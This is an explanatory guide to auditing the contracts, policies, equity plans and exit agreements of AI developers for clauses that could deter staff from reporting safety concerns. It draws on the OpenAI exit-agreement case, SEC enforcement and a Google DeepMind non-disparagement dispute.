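# Finding and sampling every employment document that can bind an AI developer's staff

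## What the audit is for and who can carry it out

An employment-document audit checks the papers that a company has its workers sign. At a company that builds advanced AI systems, one use for such an audit is to find out whether staff can report dangers without being punished. The auditor looks for deterrent clauses, meaning terms that could discourage a worker from reporting a safety concern, whether or not a court would enforce them. These clauses appear in binding documents, which include any text the company could invoke to impose a duty on a worker or take away something of value. Finding these documents is the first step, and it is harder than it sounds. No AI developer is publicly known to have undergone such an audit.

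Much of what matters to an AI model's safety happens inside the company that builds it, often before release. Engineers see test results that the company never publishes, and they know which checks a team skipped to meet a deadline. Outsiders get only the finished product and the documents released with it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies, argued in *Call on AI Companies* that employees are often the first people able to spot a dangerous development, and potentially the only ones. A recent case fits this argument. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models had gone unheeded months before the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI now faces a class action over the hack.

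Most people who see a problem seem to tell a colleague or a manager first. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a regulator that pays awards to whistleblowers, showing that three-quarters of recipients had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. This figure covers only people who eventually went outside, so it excludes those who gave up. A deterrent clause probably has most of its effect at the next step, when the company has not acted and the worker is thinking about going to a regulator, a journalist or the public.

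The clause deters workers from speaking by putting them at legal or financial risk. A confidentiality clause exposes them to a lawsuit for disclosing company information. A non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, can cover opinions and facts that are already public. Some companies tie money to the promise, as OpenAI did until 2024 with departing staff who wanted to keep their vested equity. Even workers who might win in court have good reason to keep quiet if they would have to hire a lawyer to learn whether a clause is valid and could forfeit shares worth several years' pay. They also can't always know in advance whether the law protects them. California's SB 53 protects covered employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cautions that some safety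 concerns may fall outside existing whistleblower statutes, especially outside California.

### A small example

A hypothetical company has 800 current and 300 former staff. An auditor asks for the employment contract, and the company sends the template it fills in for each new hire. The template has a confidentiality clause, followed by a sentence that lets staff report safety concerns to any government agency. The auditor finds nothing wrong with it and writes that all staff are free to speak.

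In auditing terms, the population is everything the conclusion is about, which here means every binding document of all 1,100 people. The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor picks, and the sample is what the auditor picks and reads. This auditor's frame had only one entry, the current template, and so did the sample. Nobody checked the frame for completeness, that is, whether it listed everything in the population.

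Other documents can make the conclusion wrong. Staff may hold shares under an equity plan that lets the company cancel the shares of anyone who harms its reputation. The 300 former staff may each have signed a separation agreement, a contract in which a departing worker usually gives up legal claims in return for money. A promise of silence in that agreement would not appear in the hiring template.

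An auditor can also go wrong by reading only the current version of a contract. Suppose the company added its sentence about government agencies in 2025, after 600 of the 1,100 people had signed. Unless the company later amended those 600 contracts, the auditor has read a text that more than half of the 1,100 never agreed to.

Some staff negotiate changes to the standard agreement. For example, a senior researcher who leaves after a quarrel over a model release might sign in return for a larger payment, after the company's lawyers change two sentences. There may be only a dozen such negotiated copies, but they may matter more than the other thousand because the people most likely to have one are those who had something to report.

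Reading more documents from the same list does not fix this. Suppose the old versions were harmless, and the auditor read the signed contracts of all 800 current staff without finding one deterrent clause. If 270 of the 300 former staff signed a separation agreement with such a clause, about a quarter of all current and former staff (270 of 1,100) have signed one, but the auditor's figure is still zero. Statisticians call this coverage error. It comes from gaps in the sampling frame and, unlike sampling error, does not shrink as the sample grows.

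### Who could do the work

The auditor in the example used only the documents the company sent. Whether an auditor can do better depends a good deal on who the auditor is.

A regulator can legally compel a company to produce documents or testimony. The SEC, for example, can issue subpoenas once it has opened a formal investigation, and a company that ignores one can end up in court. But a regulator's inquiry is limited to the subject it regulates. The SEC is concerned with whether a clause impedes reports to the SEC about breaches of securities law. No securities regulator has to decide the wider question of whether the same clause stops an engineer from telling a safety institute about a dangerous model.

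Government inspectors have a similar power with different limits. An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US federal agency, can subpoena documents connected with that agency's programmes and spending. An inspector general would normally reach an AI developer's documents through a government contract.

An outside auditor hired by the company has only the access that its engagement contract grants. It can request more, but its only leverage is the threat to withhold a clean report or to state openly that the company refused. Auditors of company accounts have stronger rights in some countries. British company law, for example, entitles them to see the books and get explanations from staff, but only for the audit of the accounts. Internal audit, the company's own checking department, may have the widest practical access, since its staff know which system holds what and the board can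 order every department to open its files. But those staff depend on the company for their pay and have presumably signed the same documents they would be examining.

That leaves lawyers hired by the board. They can interview staff and read the files on old disputes, which an outside auditor might never learn about. But their client is the company, and their findings may be covered by legal privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers. The board then decides what anyone else can read. The most workable arrangement is probably for the board to give an outside auditor a written right of access to named systems, and for internal audit to pull the records while the auditor watches.

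Several developers are about to hire outside auditors in any case. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that each company agreed to put internal controls in place, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the companies are to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold the first committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

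These auditors might not read staff contracts. The controls that Duball describes involve monitoring models' capabilities and alignment, and keeping models from breaking into other systems. An auditor could fairly argue that the contracts belong in the audit, because a control that relies on an employee raising the alarm depends on that employee's freedom to do so. But the company negotiates the scope of the audit, and can leave its contracts out if it does not want them read.

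Congress may eventually compel some cooperation from AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. The paper describes the evaluators as testing models and does not mention staff contracts. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

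An auditor who gains access to a company's documents may still be unable to publish the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. This precedent shows that a leading developer will let an outsider examine sensitive internal material and publish a conclusion, but that readers may have to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence. The same ground for redaction should not apply to a contract template, which contains no secrets about how to build a model. Signed copies, however, contain names, pay and negotiated terms, which a company would have good reasons to withhold. An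 auditor would do well to settle what the published report may contain before starting.

### What outsiders can see today

Without an audit, the public has to rely on companies' whistleblowing policies, which describe how staff can raise concerns, who handles them and what protection the company promises. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish one, after the outcry over its non-disparagement agreements.

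AIWI then launched a campaign to get the others to follow, which had more than 35 signatories by January 2026. The campaign page, *AI Companies*, sets out levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses only that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the full text, including the scope, the reporting channels and the investigation procedure. At Level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and, ideally, the findings of a recurring external audit. That audit would cover the reporting system and need not involve reading anyone's contract.

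The responses varied. AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of its three-page policy. OpenAI told AIWI that a revision was already under way, and in January 2026 it replaced the policy with a 13-page version. AIWI judged that the new version fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. Rocket Drew of The Information reported that one company, which the article does not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. The campaign had requested only a procedural document, so an auditor who plans to ask for contracts should not count on goodwill.

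AIWI also interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI does not give the number of interviews on its campaign page, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it suggests that asking staff what they have signed is a poor substitute for reading the documents.

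The broadest outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit collects evidence on nine AI companies and a panel of experts grades them. In the July 2026 edition, the institute found public whistleblowing policies at only two, OpenAI and Anthropic. AIWI's campaign table still lists only OpenAI, but it looks out of date because AIWI acknowledged Anthropic's policy in January. The institute also scored the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five averaged above 1.0.

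One of the 29 items comes close to the subject of a contract audit. It covers whether the company states explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic and Google scored 9, OpenAI 7, and the other six companies 0. The Future of Life Institute gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a 0 can mean either that the company makes no such exception or that nobody outside has seen one. Google's 9 may be too high, because the institute lists the company's own survey answers as the source for its scores. All nine companies scored 0 on another item, regular third-party audit and certification of the whistleblowing system.

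Even a perfect score would not show what is in the contracts. AIWI points out that internal policies create no legally enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. A worker could therefore be unsure which applies, a generous policy on the company website or a signed agreement with no exception in it.

Meta shows how much a company's policy and conduct can differ. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but undermined by its conduct. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at the company, wrote a critical memoir. Meta went to arbitration over a non-disparagement agreement she signed on leaving, and an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, at $50,000 per breach. Reading Meta's whistleblowing policy would not have revealed that agreement. The public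 learned of it because Meta enforced it, but when a signer stays quiet as intended, there is no court case or news story.

AIWI advises insiders who are thinking of speaking up to first review their confidentiality agreements, employment contract, severance terms and equity agreements. An insider who kept copies can review their own documents, but only the company can review everyone's.

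## Which documents can bind a worker

AIWI's four kinds of document are a reasonable starting point for one person checking their own position. An auditor also needs a rule for deciding which documents to include, because a document's title doesn't reliably show what it does.

A binding document is any text the company could invoke to impose a duty on a worker or take away something of value. This includes emails and intranet pages as well as contracts. It excludes a manager's spoken warnings and duties that come from the law alone. For example, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, wrongfully disclosing a trade secret is illegal under state and federal law, whatever the worker has signed.

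"Could invoke" is the most important phrase. The auditor has to judge only whether the company could plausibly cite the text to a worker, not what a court would do. "Company" includes affiliates, such as a separate entity that issues the shares, and "worker" includes contractors and people who have left. "Something of value" can be money, shares or the chance to sell shares.

Many binding documents, such as a parking policy, contain no clause that would deter staff from reporting a danger. The auditor still has to find each document before deciding that it is harmless.

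### Four ways a text can bind

The most familiar binding document is a signed promise to do something or keep quiet about something. If the worker breaks it, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop. A click on a screen usually counts as a signature.

A company policy can bind workers even if they never promised to follow it. Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason the law does not forbid, so a company can announce a rule and fire anyone who breaks it. The threat of dismissal is strongest while the worker is still employed.

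A condition attached to property may impose no duty. With some shares, for example, the holder is free to criticise the company, but the company may cancel the shares in response. The company must sue to enforce a promise, but it can enforce a condition like this by altering its own records, and the worker must then sue to get the shares back.

The fourth way is incorporation by reference, in which one document adopts the terms of another by naming it. Anyone who signs an offer letter containing the sentence "you agree to follow company policies as amended from time to time" has promised to follow the handbook, and perhaps next year's handbook too. Courts generally want the reference to be clear and the other text to be available, so the clause may fail. Still, a worker who signed a two-page letter may have accepted two hundred pages of terms, and an auditor who reads only the letter will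 miss the rest.

### From the offer letter to the exit

An offer letter sets out the job, the pay and the start date. The relevant clause lists what else the new hire accepts by signing, typically a confidentiality agreement, an arbitration agreement, company policies and the rules of an equity plan. A request for "employment agreements" should produce the offer letter but may produce nothing else, because a company can reasonably treat the letter as the whole employment agreement.

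The confidentiality and invention agreement usually comes with the offer. The worker promises to keep company information secret and hands over the rights to anything they invent on the job. An auditor should first read the definition of confidential information, because a definition that covers everything non-public also covers a failed safety test. The auditor should then check the exceptions. The Institute for Law & AI explains that since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A worker whose agreement omits this immunity may not know it exists.

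The duties a worker accepts on joining can continue after the job ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes his explanation that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined.

An arbitration agreement sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Even if it doesn't forbid anyone to speak, it can keep the dispute and its outcome out of public view. Meta obtained its emergency order against Sarah Wynn-Williams through arbitration. The auditor should check whether the proceedings are confidential and whether whistleblower claims are exempt. If the arbitration terms are in a separate document, a company might leave them out when asked for its employment agreements.

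The handbook and the code of conduct bind workers because the employer can discipline anyone who breaks them. Their rules on talking to investigators matter as much as their rules on talking to journalists. In 2015 the State Department's inspector general examined the department's 30 largest contractors and faulted 13 for policies with a "chilling effect", according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. The inspector general objected to instructions that staff "consult with the Legal Department" or a supervisor before answering government investigators' questions. An auditor who asked only for agreements would have missed those instructions.

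Workers also sign documents while employed. When KBR, a technology and engineering firm in Houston, investigated complaints of misconduct internally, its investigators had witnesses sign a statement at the start of each interview. The statement barred them from discussing the interview or its subject without the law department's permission and warned that they could be disciplined or even fired if they did. In *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), the SEC found that this wording broke Rule 21F-17, which forbids any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had enforced the statement or an employee had kept away from the SEC because of it. This was the SEC's first case over restrictive wording, according to its announcement, *Companies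 Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), and others followed.

KBR's policy did not require the form. The company included it with a manual of investigation procedures, and investigators used it. An auditor who collected every document that KBR required its staff to sign, or who asked the personnel department for its contracts, would have missed it. As part of the settlement, KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed the form since August 2011, which is hard to do without a record of who signed.

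Workers who receive equity can also be bound by two documents that few people would call employment agreements. The plan sets the rules for everyone who holds shares, options or units, and the award agreement records one person's grant. The auditor should look for any power to cancel, buy back or freeze vested holdings, and for who decides when to use it. A power the company can use at its own discretion is more threatening than one that requires a court to find misconduct.

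A worker who leaves may receive a separation agreement. Besides the waiver of legal claims, it may contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise to keep the agreement secret, and a statement that the worker has made no complaint to any authority. A settlement agreement can contain the same clauses, but it ends a particular dispute, so its terms are more likely to be specific to the worker. A company could fairly leave both out when asked for its employment agreements, because they deal with the end of employment.

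Contractors sign a services agreement, sometimes through their own company. One clause to look for requires them to warn the client before answering official questions. The State Department's inspector general criticised terms that required consultants to give the contracting company "prompt written notice" if they received a subpoena for confidential information, so that the company could seek a protective order. Contractors are not employees, so a literal reading of "employment agreements" leaves out these contracts.

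### The OpenAI case

The best-known case at an AI developer shows how several documents can work together. Kelsey Piper broke the story in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Vox, 17 May 2024), having seen the exit agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

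The forum post *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, which relies on Piper's reporting, describes a single line in the employment contract under which staff who refused to sign a "general release" on leaving would lose even their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. A general release is ordinarily just a waiver of legal claims, so new hires had little warning of the ban on criticism, which was in a separate document that the company would produce only when the person left. An auditor who asked for employment agreements would have received the line about the release, but might well have passed over it as routine.

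The post's author argues that the agreement was unenforceable because contract law does not generally allow surprises of this kind. This is an informed guess, since the author had not seen the contracts or researched California law. In any case, most of the departing staff signed.

Departing OpenAI employees received a termination letter. Vox published its wording on 22 May, in a second report based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Holders of vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the letter for OpenAI. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement that went with it. In return for signing, leavers got only the equity they had already earned. A request for employment agreements might have produced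 the restrictive agreement, but it would not have covered the letter, which contained the deadline and the threat of losing vested units.

OpenAI's power to take back equity a person already owned came from the incorporation documents of a separate holding company that handled its equity, not from either paper. Under these documents, a former employee who did not sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. The company could also, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed. It could also decide who took part in tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of a private company's equity can sell it for cash. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed these documents on 10 April 2023.

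Someone who asks for employment agreements would not usually expect to receive a holding company's founding documents. Piper found them because OpenAI had cited them as the source of its authority.

OpenAI also used emails and covering letters to press people to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the termination letter allowed 60. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". When another refused to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers with a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed the release "as required by company policy". Units are worth little to a holder who cannot sell them, so this threat could work without OpenAI cancelling any units. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible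 to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox found these statements hard to reconcile with the executives' signatures on the documents. If the executives knew about the provision, they had a reason not to volunteer the papers to an auditor, and if they didn't, they could not have told an auditor what was in the documents they had signed.

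On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It was releasing a majority of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and would drop the clause from its exit papers. OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting people who had signed "a standard exit agreement", and it made an exception for anyone whose non-disparagement provision was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Workers would normally have to bargain for such a promise, so the exception probably applied mostly to people who had negotiated their exits. The release did not lift the confidentiality duties that staff had accepted on joining. Vox also noted that OpenAI had not committed to letting everyone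 sell their equity regardless of what they had signed or said.

AIWI cites an estimate from a post on the online forum LessWrong that more than 500 people may have signed these agreements. Only five have publicly disclosed that OpenAI released them. Nobody has to announce a release, so the others may also be free, and outsiders cannot tell who is still under a mutual clause.

### What officials have asked for

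Even people who knew about the OpenAI case have defined the set of relevant documents too narrowly. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August about OpenAI's "employment, severance, non-disparagement, and non-disclosure agreements". He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions and, if so, for copies of the new versions. His letter does not mention equity plans or the holding company, although Vox had described the holding company's papers ten weeks earlier. OpenAI could have fully answered his request without handing over the document that gave it power over people's units.

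Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* describes a letter in which whistleblowers who had complained to the SEC about OpenAI called on the agency to obtain every employment, severance, investor or other agreement that contains a nondisclosure agreement. The request would cover some equity documents, but it could miss a plan that lets the company cancel shares for harm to its reputation, because such a plan need not contain any nondisclosure terms.

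The SEC's examiners, who inspect financial firms, look beyond contracts. In October 2016 their office issued an alert to investment advisers and broker-dealers about the whistleblower rules. WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016) lists the documents under review as compliance manuals, codes of ethics, employment agreements and severance agreements. The law firm also lists the clauses that examiners look for:

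- a limit on the kinds of information that an employee may give to the SEC or other authorities
- a waiver, on leaving, of any money award for reporting to the government
- a statement by the employee that they have not assisted in any investigation of the firm
- a ban on disclosing confidential information, with no exception for the SEC
- a duty to notify the firm or get its consent before disclosing, with no such exception
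- permission to disclose only what the law requires, with no exception for voluntary reports

A clause that permits only disclosures required by law is easy to misread as a protection for workers who report concerns. The law seldom requires such reports, so the clause does not cover a worker who makes one voluntarily.

The examiners' list of documents was open-ended but did not name equity plans, settlements, contractor agreements or forms like KBR's. An auditor concerned with AI safety would also have to look for clauses that block reports to recipients other than the SEC.

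California's *SB 53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers more kinds of text. It bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, entering into or enforcing any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents covered employees from making certain disclosures. The ban therefore applies to policies that a company adopts without anyone's signature, and to the enforcement of contracts that it entered into years before the law existed.

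The statute is much narrower about people. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be covered. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists. The information must concern either a breach of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A separate provision forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures under the state's general whistleblower law.

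The section does not mention independent contractors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect them (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026). The word "prevents" is also open to dispute. A lawyer could argue that a condition on shares does not prevent disclosure, because the holder can still speak and accept the loss. An auditor looking for deterrent clauses can use SB 53's list of documents and ignore its limits on which workers are covered, whom they may tell and what they may disclose.

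### Hard cases

American handbooks often state that they are not contracts. This disclaimer protects the company against employees who might sue over a promise in the handbook. It does not stop the company from dismissing someone who breaks a rule, so the handbook belongs on the list of documents that can bind a worker.

A reminder email that only repeats a departing worker's existing duties creates no new ones, and listing every such email would overwhelm an auditor. But a reminder can still frighten people, and Rule 21F-17 covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement as well as enforcement. A workable test is to list an email if it adds a duty, deadline or penalty missing from the document it refers to. Otherwise the auditor can keep it as evidence of how the company uses that document.

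An unsigned template binds nobody by itself, but the auditor lists it because signed copies may exist. An unsigned agreement can also harm a worker if another document penalises refusing to sign it. Kokotajlo never signed the exit agreement, so he never promised not to criticise OpenAI. But under the holding company's papers, he could lose his units for not signing, and he put those units at about 85% of his family's net worth.

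Agency workers do their job at the developer but have a contract with a staffing firm. In footnotes to its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI says that members of the "extended workforce" may be under their own employer's code of conduct "rather than or in addition to" OpenAI's policies, and asks them to take concerns to that employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The developer may have no right to sue on the staffing firm's contract, but it can often get the firm to enforce the terms or replace the worker. The auditor should therefore ask for the developer's contract with each staffing firm and the standard terms that the firm gives its workers, and record any refusal.

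A developer that buys a start-up outright usually acquires the power to invoke the start-up's contracts, including separation agreements with people who left before the purchase and never worked for the developer. Those agreements belong on the list even though they don't name the developer. If the developer only hired the team or bought some of the assets, the old contracts may have stayed with the seller, and the auditor needs the purchase agreement to find out.

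### Following references outward

Researchers can make a routine of the steps that led Piper to the holding company. They start with one document, list every other document it depends on, obtain those, and do the same with each. OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026 is a good starting point because anyone can read it.

The auditor first lists the documents that the company names. OpenAI's policy directs staff to a Behavior Spec, Employee Handbooks and unnamed "company policies", and suppliers to a Supplier Code of Conduct. "Handbooks" is plural, so the auditor should ask how many there are and who gets which. The policy also mentions security policies, policies on AI safety, legal holds (orders to preserve records) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A country appendix adds terms for the European Union, India, Ireland, Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that other documents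 may vary by country too.

On a second pass, the researcher looks for other documents that the wording implies exist. OpenAI counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, so there should be a rule about who can authorise a disclosure. It also forbids mishandling "restricted data" and using "non-approved communication channels", so there is probably a scheme for classifying data and a list of approved channels. A worker who wanted to know whether they could message a journalist about a safety test would need to see all three.

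The policy is itself a binding document. Investigators report their findings on misconduct to managers, who decide on any disciplinary action. The policy also makes an exception that always lets staff report concerns to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. An auditor would want to check whether the handbooks and security policies repeat that exception, because an employee who reads only the security policy would otherwise miss it.

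OpenAI publicly links to only one of the documents on conduct, the Supplier Code of Conduct, so an outsider cannot get much further. An auditor with access keeps reading until a full round reveals no new titles. The search eventually ends because company documents mostly refer to one another.

However, following references from one document to another turns up only the documents that others mention. An offer letter is unlikely to mention a manual of investigation procedures, so an auditor who started from KBR's offer letter would probably never have reached the witness form. It is safer to start from an offer letter, an equity award, an exit package, a contractor agreement, and the procedures of every department that asks staff to sign documents.

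### Whether the list ever ends

A company's lawyers could object that this definition has no limit. Every expenses rule imposes a duty and every instruction from a manager is a text, so a firm with thousands of staff would spend years producing documents, and the auditor would have to read rules on minor matters such as parking.

A long list is manageable because the auditor does not have to read everything on it with equal care. Listing documents takes far less time than reading them. The workload at this stage depends on the number of different texts, and one template may account for a thousand signed copies. Suppose a developer has 400 different texts. The auditor searches all of them for words such as "confidential", "disparage", "forfeit", "consent" and "media", and finds that 90 contain at least one. Someone reads those 90 in full, plus a few dozen of the rest to check that the search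 works. A small team could do this in a few weeks.

Screening documents by title would be even quicker, but it would have failed in both of the cases with the best evidence, because a busy reader would set aside titles like "Investigation procedures" and "incorporation documents".

Email remains a problem because nobody can list every message from every manager, and a search for "confidential" would return too many messages to review. The practical course is to search only messages that accompany a document for signature or answer a question about one, and to state that limit in the findings. This will miss some threats, such as a manager's one-line message before a product launch. A narrower definition would miss those too, along with the holding company's papers.

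## Templates, signed copies and versions over time

The terms a worker agreed to are in the copy that worker signed, so an auditor needs signed copies as well as a complete list of the kinds of document that can bind a worker. The company prepares those copies from a template, which its lawyers can rewrite at any time.

Rewriting the template doesn't change contracts that people have already signed, because one side generally can't alter a contract alone. If a developer deletes a ban on criticism from its template on 1 November, the ban still binds someone who signed on 31 October, but not someone who signs the new text on 2 November. The earlier signer remains bound until both sides amend the contract, a later agreement replaces it, the company gives up its right to enforce the ban, or the law makes the clause void.

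The latest version of a handbook usually applies to current staff who promised to follow company policies "as amended". An auditor who is used to handbooks can easily make the mistake of assuming that the latest version of a contract also applies to all current staff.

### The Google DeepMind contracts

A dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, depends on this difference. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined the laboratory in May 2023 and resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She then criticised Google in public, including in a BBC interview, although her contract forbade this for the rest of her life. She had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking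 on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

Her colleagues in Britain found similar clauses in their own contracts. The Washington Post examined one contract, interviewed two current employees and reported the dispute on 3 November. It found that dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984* (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). Many had signed the clause as a condition of getting the job (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

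A Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the ban against former staff. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its contracts for new hires. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google also has internal channels for safety concerns.

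The employees want Google to remove the clause from contracts they have already signed. They argue that an executive's assurance leaves them unsure what they can say (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). One of them told the Post that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

The value of the assurance depends on its wording, and press accounts differ on that. Radar Digital reports that Google "does not apply" the restriction to former employees, which describes a practice that new managers could change. Breese reports that Google will not enforce it, which is a promise. An English court might hold Google to a clear promise if a worker had relied on it, but the worker would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. The executive was also speaking to current UK staff, so people who left years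 ago may never have heard the assurance.

In Google's favour, none of these reports describes the company suing anyone under the clause. British law also protects some disclosures in the public interest, including those made after a worker leaves, and the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. But the protection has conditions, and a researcher who tells a newspaper that Google's safety testing is poor may not meet them. It would not be hard for Google to do what the employees want, because a company can give up its own rights in writing without collecting signatures from staff.

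After the change, new hires may still have to promise not to criticise Google while they work there. Radar Digital reports that Google removed the part of the clause that extended the ban beyond the end of employment, and International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) likewise describes the end of "post-employment restrictions". The A.V. Club, however, reports that Google has begun removing the agreement itself. Comparing the old and new texts would settle the question, but Google has not published them.

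Nobody outside Google knows how many people the lifelong ban binds. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the London office at 1,200 people, but that is the number a proposed union would represent. The ban could bind more people, because it also covers former staff, or fewer, if Google added the clause only in a later version of the contract. Google has not disclosed when it introduced the clause or when it changed the template.

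Steinhorn writes that by 1 December the company was looking to amend the existing contracts retroactively, but she doesn't quote Google or give a source. She also reports Liguori's conclusion that no other leading developer has such a restrictive clause. Liguori can't have seen every developer's contracts, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreement also banned criticism for life.

The case casts doubt on the score of 9 out of 10 that the Future of Life Institute gave Google in July for stating that such clauses cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. Google's policy may well contain that statement, but its British researchers' contracts contained a lifelong ban at the same time.

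### Building a version register

Google could answer the open questions with a version register, which lists every template with its date, who received it and what changed. Here is part of one for an invented developer.

| Version | Recipients | First and last signature | Rule on criticism | What the company did about earlier copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-1 | UK employees | March 2019 to June 2022 | Banned during employment | Nothing (first version) |
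| UK-2 | UK employees | July 2022 to October 2026 | Banned for life | Left UK-1 copies in force |
| UK-3 | UK employees | November 2026 onwards | Banned during employment | Told staff by email that it would not enforce UK-2 after they leave |
| UK-C1 | UK contractors | January 2021 onwards | Banned for life | Nothing (first version) |

In the fourth row, the company corrected its employee contract in November 2026 but still sends contractors the lifelong ban, because a different department maintains the contractor template. A register that covered only employees would make the problem look solved for all new joiners.

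For a full register, the auditor should also record which company in the group is the employer, who approved the text, where the exact wording is stored, and which clauses differ from the previous version. The entry should quote the old and new sentences. A description such as "minor legal updates", which the lawyers who turned UK-1 into UK-2 might have used, is not adequate.

The legal department's drafts are the natural place to start because they often show why a clause changed, though they don't prove that anyone received the text. The templates in the electronic signature system are better evidence of what the company sent, but the system may hold nothing from before the company bought it. Outside law firms often keep the versions they drafted, including ones the client has lost, and they may have written contracts for a foreign office without headquarters reviewing them.

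These sources will give different dates. Suppose the lawyers approve UK-3 on 1 October, somebody loads it into the signature system on 20 October, and a candidate who received UK-2 on 15 October signs that version on 3 November. Both the approval date and the signing date would wrongly suggest that this person signed UK-3. The register should therefore record separate dates for each version's approval, first use, last use, first signature and last signature. Where two versions' dates overlap, only the signed copy can show which text a person has.

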